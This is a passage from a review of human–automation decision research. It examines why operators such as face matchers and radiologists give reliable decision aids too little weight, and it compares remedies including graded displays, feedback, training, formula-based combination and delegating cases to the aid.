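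When the aid is right, the two strategies look almost the same. On the hard images, the operator who shifts overrules 14% of correct answers and the one who defers 15%. In the 2017 study, the aid was wrong on only about 7 of each participant's 100 aided trials, which may partly explain why the two models fitted equally well.

In Carragher and Hancock's fifth experiment, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy less on easy pairs of faces than on hard ones. The reverse would happen if people only deferred to the system. If people who were right on 94% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones deferred half the time, wrong advice would lower their accuracy by 47 percentage points on the easy pairs and 23 on the hard ones. A criterion shift of 0.57 would lower it by about 10 and 21 points. People's own impressions must therefore have partly determined when they overruled the system, although a mixture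 of deferring and shifting the criterion would also allow this.

Experimenters could also record the operator's own answer before showing the aid's. Hua (2023), in a student thesis, had 56 people judge each pair of faces, then see the system's answer, then give a final answer. Adding a confidence rating to the first answer would let the experimenter check whether people mostly abandon answers they were unsure of, as a criterion shift predicts, or abandon sure and unsure answers equally often. But people may defend an answer they have just given, and operators usually hear a real alarm before they have made up their minds.

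### Why people shift too little

Whichever strategy people use, they give a good aid less weight than it deserves. The simplest explanation is that people are generally reluctant to move their criterion, as detection experiments without any aid also show. *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement* (2024) describes a task in which one kind of signal was more common than the other, so the best criterion was off centre. An aid that combined the evidence with the base rates moved participants' criteria towards the best setting, so they had evidently fallen short of it without help.

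Unlike distrust of machines, a general reluctance also fits people's excessive response to worthless warnings. But it doesn't explain why, on some trials, operators seem to adopt the aid's answer outright. It should also hamper people working with a human partner, but McCarley found human pairs much more efficient than operators with aids, though part of that difference may come from how efficiency is calculated. The cause of the reluctance is also left unexplained.

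#### Low trust

An operator who thought the aid was right on only 76% of trials, but otherwise reasoned perfectly, would use criteria of ±0.57, almost the same as those of the 2017 participants. Underestimating the aid and shifting the criteria too little can therefore produce identical responses, so researchers have to ask people how accurate they believe the aid is.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* examined how 160 Americans recruited online combined an aid's answers with their own. Each person matched 40 pairs of faces alone and then 40 with a simulated recognition system that was right on 95% of pairs. Participants read this figure in the instructions and saw three examples of how the system worked, including one error. When asked before the aided pairs, 130 said they trusted the system to help them.

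Average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system. People who trusted the system typically gained 10 points, compared with about 6 for those who did not, although the two groups were similarly accurate alone. Both groups still ended below 95%. If the 30 people who did not trust the system had gained as much as everyone else, the overall average would have been only about 0.7 points higher, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 95%.

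People who trusted the system also accepted more of its mistakes. On the two pairs where its answer was wrong, they averaged 1.06 correct, compared with 1.33 for the doubters. Both groups had averaged about 1.55 on such pairs when working alone. Accepting these mistakes did little harm because the system was so rarely wrong. With a worse system, the more trusting group could easily have done worse than the doubters.

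The researchers did not assign people to trust or distrust the system, so something else about the doubters might explain their smaller gains. A yes-or-no question is also a crude measure of trust. People's ratings of their trust in the system minus their confidence in themselves correlated at 0.32 with the share of the possible improvement they achieved, so trust is somewhat related to how well people use an aid but leaves most of the differences between them unexplained.

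#### Overconfidence

Perhaps people trust the aid well enough but are overconfident in their own judgement. Sieck and Arkes tested this idea in three experiments in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (2005). Participants used five cues to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment also points to overconfidence.

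On average, the face-matching participants underestimated their own accuracy. After the unaided pairs, they guessed that they had been right 64% of the time, when the true figure was 82%, and they put the system's accuracy at 88%. Anyone who acted on those two beliefs would almost never have overruled the system and would have scored about 95%. Overconfidence may explain the shortfall of a minority. The 25 people who believed they were better than the system achieved 22% of their possible improvement, compared with 60% for the others.

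A person can think poorly of their overall ability and still feel certain about a particular face. Participants' general confidence had no reliable relation to their accuracy, so these ratings may be a poor measure of how sure they were when they overruled the system. A confidence rating on every pair would measure that directly.

#### Saving effort

The ideal weights for combining a graded aid's readings with one's own judgment are hard to find, but Bartlett and McCarley doubt that this caused the shortfall, because rough weights do nearly as well. They suggest that participants may instead have ignored the readings to avoid having to take in and remember a number each time.

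On this view, the shortfall need not be a mistake. Everyone in the 2017 experiments received the same $10, and each session had 200 scored trials plus practice. In the standard case, perfect use of the aid's readings gives only 1.5 more correct answers per 100 trials than perfect use of its yes-or-no answers. Moving from the fitted criteria to the best ones would change about six answers in 100 and add 2.5 correct ones. Participants could hardly have noticed that gain from the feedback. An operator who values an easier shift might reasonably give up a few points of accuracy, but this would still count as a shortfall because the benchmark measures only accuracy.

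This is a good explanation for why participants ignored the readings, but it doesn't explain well why they did worse than the aid. They could have been right 93% of the time with less effort by copying the aid on every trial, but they studied the images and were right about 90% of the time.

Bartlett and McCarley also describe an easy rule for using the readings, which is to follow the aid when its reading is strong and otherwise trust oneself. In the standard case, with a cutoff of about 0.55, an operator using this rule would have to judge only 15% of the images and would be right on 95.6% of trials. That is better than the best possible use of a yes-or-no aid. (Finding the right cutoff would take some experience.)

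Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found that people did not increase their dependence on the aid enough when the task got harder. This counts against a version of the effort explanation in which looking at an image takes almost no effort and the hard part is answering against one's own impression. Copying the aid would then be tiring too, but people would be expected to lean on it more when the images are difficult and their own impressions are faint. The loss of accuracy was also substantial, which makes it harder to describe as a reasonable trade for a little less work.

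Incentives and time limits have so far provided only weak tests of effort. The aid improved d' by 0.10 more for participants who won or lost five points per answer than for those without points, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.47, so the effect of points could be anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. A rise from 90% to 95% correct would have earned about 50 extra points, which could not be exchanged for anything. In Hua's thesis, limiting each pair of faces to 2, 5 or 10 seconds did not significantly affect performance.

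#### Responsibility for the outcome

The operator makes the final decision and may feel that simply repeating the aid's answer is not doing the job. Depending on the workplace, operators may also find their own errors easier or harder to defend than errors they copied from the aid.

The 2017 instructions may have encouraged this feeling by telling participants to use their "own best judgement", which a conscientious volunteer might take as a request to contribute something. The face-matching participants also seem to have expected to overrule good advice. Although they knew the system was right on 95% of pairs, 79% of them predicted they would score below 95% with its help, and the average prediction was 81.5%. They may have meant to rely on their own judgement, or may not have realised that copying the system would guarantee a higher score than they predicted.

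None of this is direct evidence that responsibility matters, because nobody in these experiments had to answer for a mistake and the researchers did not vary who was responsible. If responsibility does matter, its effect should be larger for a radiologist or a border officer than for a volunteer in an experiment.

### Comparing the explanations in one experiment

An experimenter could separate mistaken beliefs from the other explanations by asking participants, before the aided trials, how accurate they think they and the aid are. The contingent criterion formula in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* uses those two estimates to calculate the criteria that someone with those beliefs should adopt. If a participant's actual criteria match the calculated ones, low trust or overconfidence explains the shortfall, but if the participant shifts their criteria less than their beliefs justify,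 something else is the cause.

To test for a general reluctance to shift, the experimenter could replace the aid's answer with a statement of odds. Before each image, the screen would read "93% of images like this are orange" or "93% of images like this are blue". This gives participants the same information as the aid's answer, but with no machine to distrust or defer to. If they shift their criterion just as little, the problem has nothing to do with automation. If they shift it more, something about taking advice from a machine holds them back. To find out whether it is the effort or the responsibility, the experimenter could pay participants for accuracy in some sessions and tell them in others that the aid's maker will answer for its errors.

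## Trying to reduce the shortfall

If operators underuse a good aid, a designer can try to help them combine its judgments with their own by changing the display, the incentives or the training. If that fails, the designer can use a formula to combine the judgments or let the aid decide alone. Designers usually try changing the display first because it is cheap and doesn't change anyone's job.

### Showing how sure the aid is

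An obvious way to improve on a yes-or-no answer is to show how strong the aid's evidence is. Bartlett and McCarley found no measurable benefit from this in the 2017 dot experiments, where d' rose by 0.48 with graded readings and by 0.55 with the plain answer. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.27 in favour of the readings to 0.41 in favour of the plain answer. Perfect users would have gained about 0.3 more from the readings than from the plain answer, so participants probably did not get the readings' full value, although they may have gained a small benefit.

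The participants may not have known how to interpret a reading like 2.14. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) kept the dot images and the 93%-accurate aid but changed how the aid expressed its confidence. Some participants saw the raw value, some a confidence rating and some a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is for one kind of image than for the other. In the standard case, a reading of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4.5 to 1, and a reading of 2.14 to about 600 to 1, so showing the ratio spares the operator the hardest conversion. In a further experiment, the aid expressed its confidence in words, with or without a spatial display.

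Performance was similar in every format and close to that of the least efficient benchmark rules. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that a new format is unlikely to improve performance dramatically. Their result makes it less plausible that people ignored the readings in 2017 only because they couldn't interpret them.

Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 review lists six studies by other researchers that found graded aids helped, and two that found no benefit. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) describes several of these studies. In a driving simulator, people drove better with a warning that grew louder with the danger of a skid or collision than with one of constant loudness, which made them react too abruptly. In a navigation task where people had to get close to a target without hitting it, a circle that grew with the uncertainty about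 the target's position helped them avoid it. In a cockpit task, a graded alert improved decisions most when participants were busy.

In these tasks, the operator has to decide how strongly to react or what to attend to next, and the strength of a warning helps with both decisions. A participant sorting dots, by contrast, has one image to look at and two keys to choose from. Graded displays may therefore help people divide their attention and scale their responses without helping them combine evidence, though none of these experiments tested that explanation.

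Swanson's own experiment was closer to the dot task. Participants searched arrays of irregular shapes, presented as cells, for one that was more distorted than the rest. Some had a yes-or-no aid with a d' of 2. Others had an equally sensitive aid that answered "uncertain" when its evidence was weak, in one of three versions with progressively wider uncertain zones. All the aids improved performance, but the advantage of those that could answer "uncertain" over the yes-or-no aid was only a trend.

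The table shows why a large advantage was unlikely. It gives the best possible results for an operator who also has a d' of 2 and errs independently of the aid.

| Aid | Share of cases with a definite answer | Aid's accuracy on those cases | Best accuracy for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 100% | 84% | 90.3% |
| Narrow uncertain zone | 81% | 90% | 91.3% |
| Medium uncertain zone | 62% | 94% | 91.1% |
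| Wide uncertain zone | 50% | 96% | 90.3% |
| Full reading | – | – | 92.1% |

Even a perfect user would gain only one percentage point from the best of the three graded aids and nothing from the most cautious one. Swanson suggests that the placement of these zones may explain why studies of graded aids disagree. In an earlier baggage screening experiment by McCarley, people were more willing to use a graded aid than a yes-or-no aid, but they preferred one that gave a definite answer more often.

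### Wording and timing

Designers can also change what they tell operators about the aid and when operators see its answer. Most of this research concerns searching mammograms for rare cancers, where researchers worry that trusting the aid makes people stop searching too early. *The message matters* cites work by Kunar and Watson in which people searched more thoroughly when told the aid was less accurate. The same message would presumably do harm where operators already overrule the aid too often.

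Telling operators the aid's true accuracy does not reliably help either. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, researchers varied the aid's accuracy and whether they disclosed it, and disclosing it made decisions worse. Participants may have trusted the alarms too much because they mistook the aid's overall accuracy for the accuracy of its alarms, which was lower because only 12 of the 200 mammograms contained a cancer.

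Delaying the aid's advice has given a more encouraging result. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared an aid that marked suspicious areas from the start with one whose marks appeared only after the participant had searched the image. People missed fewer cancers when they searched first, without raising more false alarms. This is a gain in sensitivity, because a shift of criterion alone would also have increased false alarms. The gain may depend on the aid marking particular places, since the timing of a plain yes-or-no answer made little difference in the baggage experiments described earlier.

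Kunar also let some participants decide whether to call up the aid, and few did. Professionals can be just as reluctant. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula that predicted heart disease accurately in an emergency room while doctors had to use it. When the researchers made it optional, the doctors used it for 2.8% of patients.

### Points and feedback

Rewarding accuracy with points did not clearly help either, since the gain was 0.58 with points and 0.48 without them, which is not a credible difference. Bartlett and McCarley leave open whether stronger incentives would work.

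Every participant in the dot experiments received feedback on each answer, and the teams still fell short. Sieck and Arkes tried to correct people's view of their own ability. In their juror experiments, participants also stated their confidence in each judgment, and they saw the 77% accurate equation's answer only if they clicked a button. In the first experiment, with 114 students, telling participants the correct answer after each judgment did not reduce their overconfidence.

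In the second experiment, some of the 148 participants saw bar charts that compared their average confidence with their actual accuracy. The charts had no apparent effect. Others had to stop every 40 trials and say whether, when they disagreed with the equation, they had been right at least half the time. They later looked at the equation on 39–48% of trials, compared with 26–29% for the rest, but they were no less overconfident. Sieck and Arkes suspect that the question got participants used to consulting the equation.

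In the third experiment, the researchers made the charts harder to ignore. After viewing each one, participants had to recall their confidence and accuracy and work out how far to adjust their confidence. They then consulted the equation on 68% of trials, compared with 48% in a control group. They also agreed with it more often (87% of trials against 78%) and were right more often (68% against 64%).

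This is the clearest success for feedback, but the trained group still scored nine points below the equation. They also got no better at choosing when to overrule it. They thought 54% of their overrides were right, but the true figure was about 20%, compared with about 25% in the control group. The whole gain therefore came from agreeing more often with the equation, which was more accurate than they were.

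Showing people the aid's record next to their own may help too. Swanson describes research in which people relied more on an aid after learning how well they and the aid had each performed. However, people who learned why an aid might make mistakes relied on a poor aid as much as on a good one.

### Practice and time pressure

If people come to like an aid by using it, requiring them to use it for a time might teach them good habits. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, with a task in which participants gathered evidence about ship movements with the help of a machine learning aid. Participants first had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Afterwards they could choose how much evidence to gather and when to use the aid.

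When trained participants were free to choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they did better than on trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues see this as a promising approach where operators want to keep their freedom to decide. Any useful aid should raise performance above the unaided level, though, so this comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed. Measuring that would require comparing trained people with others who have the same aid and the same freedom but no compulsory practice.

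Time pressure is not something a designer would normally add as a remedy, but it might push people to lean on the aid. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. (An earlier experiment with easier faces had shown the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.)

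| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct (worked out from the published averages) | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answer correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Coin-flip rule | 77.6% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Switched between "same" and "different" | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |

The system helped most at 2 seconds, raising accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 12 at 10 seconds. Participants also switched answers most often at 2 seconds, but Hua and colleagues point out that people under more pressure had more chances to switch because more of their first answers were wrong. Final accuracy was still lowest at 2 seconds, and in all three conditions it was almost exactly what the coin-flip rule predicts. Participants seem to have settled about half of their disagreements with the system in its favour however long they had looked, so there is little sign that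 pressure made them any better at combining its judgments with their own.

Although their score matched the coin-flip rule, participants did not switch at random. When the system was right and they were wrong, they switched in roughly 70% of cases if their first answer was a guess, 45% if they had rated it "probably" right, and 25% if they had rated it "definitely" right. This pattern is consistent with people weighing their own evidence, but they gave it far too much weight. Their "definitely" answers were correct only 74% of the time, or odds of less than three to one, while the system's answers had odds of 12 to one. If the two erred independently, participants should have switched every time they disagreed with the system.

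They also followed the system's mistakes. When it was wrong about a pair, their accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 44% of the initial value at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues could not show that time pressure made this worse, but each person saw only two such pairs in each condition.

### Letting a formula combine the judgments

None of these remedies brought people close to the best possible performance. A more drastic option is to have the operator rate each case without seeing the aid's answer, then have software combine the rating with the aid's reading. Hua and colleagues cite face-matching studies in which combining independent human and algorithm decisions in this way beat either alone.

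In the 2017 experiments, a formula that combined participants' impressions with the aid's readings would have closed the whole gap of 1.00 d', or 0.92 of it with equal weights. Operators can't enter an exact impression, but a coarse rating is nearly as good. The next table gives the best formula's accuracy in the standard case, where operators choose one of two answers and mark it "probably" or "definitely", which makes a four-step rating.

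| Operator enters | Aid supplies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes or no | 93.3% |
| Four-step rating | Yes or no | 94.5% |
| Yes or no | Full reading | 95.6% |
| Four-step rating | Full reading | 96.2% |
| Exact impression | Full reading | 96.4% |

When the aid answers only yes or no and the operator gives a four-step rating, the formula amounts to following the aid unless the operator is "definitely" sure of the opposite. When the aid gives a full reading, accuracy reaches 95.6% even if the operator answers only yes or no, compared with about 90% for the 2017 participants.

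The formula also corrects for overconfidence. If past cases show that one operator's "definitely" is right 74% of the time and another's 97%, the formula can weight their ratings accordingly. This requires a record of cases with known outcomes, which many workplaces lack. A border agency, for example, may never find out about the impostors it let through.

Operators must also enter their ratings before they see the aid's answer. Otherwise their ratings will reflect it, and the formula will count the aid's evidence twice. Operators may also try less hard if they know that software will make the final decision. If that lowered an operator's d' from 2 to 1.5 in the standard case, the best possible accuracy would fall from 96.4% to 95.3%, which is still well above what people achieve when they combine the evidence themselves.

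### Letting the aid decide

Combining the operator's and aid's answers with a formula adds little when the aid is much better than the operator. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, operators' first answers were right 65.3% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.8, and the system's d' was about 2.85. If the operator's and system's errors were independent, the best formula would be right on 93.0% of pairs, only 0.7 points more than the system alone. A correlation of 0.28 between their errors would eliminate that gain. An equal-weight formula would be right on about 90% of pairs, which is worse than the system alone.

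Letting the system decide would have reduced errors from 21 to 8 per 100 pairs. In the 2017 experiments, the best-decides rule would have raised the average d' by 0.29. A designer needs much less information to apply this rule than to build a formula.

The designer can also divide the cases between the aid and the operator. Software could apply Bartlett and McCarley's simple rule for graded readings by accepting the aid's answer when its reading is strong and sending the operator only the other images, without the aid's answer. The system would not rely on the operator to follow the rule. In the standard case, this would leave 44 errors per 1,000 images, compared with 67 for the aid alone. The gain will be smaller if the images that are hard for the aid are also hard for people, because the operator will do worse on them.

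### Why keep a human decision

There are good reasons not to delegate every case to the aid, even when it is more accurate on average. Its measured reliability applies only to the kinds of cases it was tested on. If a border agency installs new cameras or criminals find a new way to disguise a face, the aid may fail on many cases in a row, and someone who still examines cases has a chance of noticing. A person may also have information the aid lacks, such as the clinical histories that improved the radiologists' assessments.

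Operators who hand all their cases to the aid also lose the practice they would need if it broke down. Swanson found no reliable difference in learning between people who trained with an aid and people who trained alone, but her participants still judged every case themselves.

Some errors also seriously harm particular people. Hua and colleagues note that mistakes by face recognition systems have had life-changing consequences, and that organisations often add a human operator to catch them and take responsibility for the final decision. Someone a border agency wrongly turns away needs a person to review the case.

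Sieck and Arkes discuss a weaker reason: a statistical advantage may seem irrelevant to the case at hand. A doctor may know that an aid is right 87% of the time and that doctors are right 74% of the time, but not whether this patient is one of those the aid gets wrong. But if the doctor has no further information, following the aid still gives this patient the better chance. Sieck and Arkes also mention the feeling that it is dehumanising to let an equation decide. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent much of his career comparing statistical and clinical predictions, thought it shabby to give up accuracy because of that feeling.

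The stronger reasons justify having a responsible person, but that person need not combine the evidence in their head. Hua and colleagues' participants were a poor safeguard because seeing a wrong answer from the system led many of them to abandon a correct one. An organisation could instead have an operator and a yes-or-no aid judge each case separately, and send disagreements to a second operator who sees neither answer. In the standard case, the second operator would judge about 20% of cases and overall accuracy would be 95.7%, if all three err independently. A person would make the final decision in every disputed case, and nobody would have to weigh the aid's advice against their own impression.

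### Checking that a remedy improved the combination

With a good aid, anything that makes people agree with it more will usually raise their accuracy, as the feedback in Sieck and Arkes's third experiment did. But agreeing more would do harm if the aid got worse. Testing the remedy with a poor aid as well would show whether it helps people judge when to agree or only makes them agree more.

The table shows the results this test would give for an operator who has a d' of 2 and, like the 2017 participants, starts with a criterion shift of 0.57.

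| After the remedy, the operator | Correct with the 93% aid | Correct with the 60% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Still shifts by 0.57 | 92.3% | 83.2% |
| Shifts twice as far with any aid | 94.8% | 76.8% |
| Shifts by the best amount for each aid | 94.9% | 84.6% |

An experimenter who used only the 93% aid could not tell the last two operators apart. With the 60% aid, the operator who doubled the shift regardless would do worse than before, and much worse than the 84.1% they could reach alone.

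If a second aid is impractical, the experimenter can look at overrides. A remedy that improves the combination should make a larger share of overrides correct, or at least reduce overrides mainly where operators are unsure of themselves. Sieck and Arkes's trained participants did not meet this test, because only about a fifth of their overrides were right.

The experimenter should measure the distance from the benchmark as well as the gain from the aid. Hua and colleagues' 2-second condition had the largest gain of the three, but its participants finished with the lowest accuracy. Each person needs a new unaided block after the remedy, since training or pressure may have changed how well they see the signals on their own.

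Finally, the groups have to be large enough. If shortfalls vary between people as much as they did in 2017, an experiment with 36 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.4 d'. Detecting an improvement of 0.2 d' with the same probability would take about 140 people per group, so experiments the size of Bartlett and McCarley's could easily have missed a remedy that closed a quarter of the gap.
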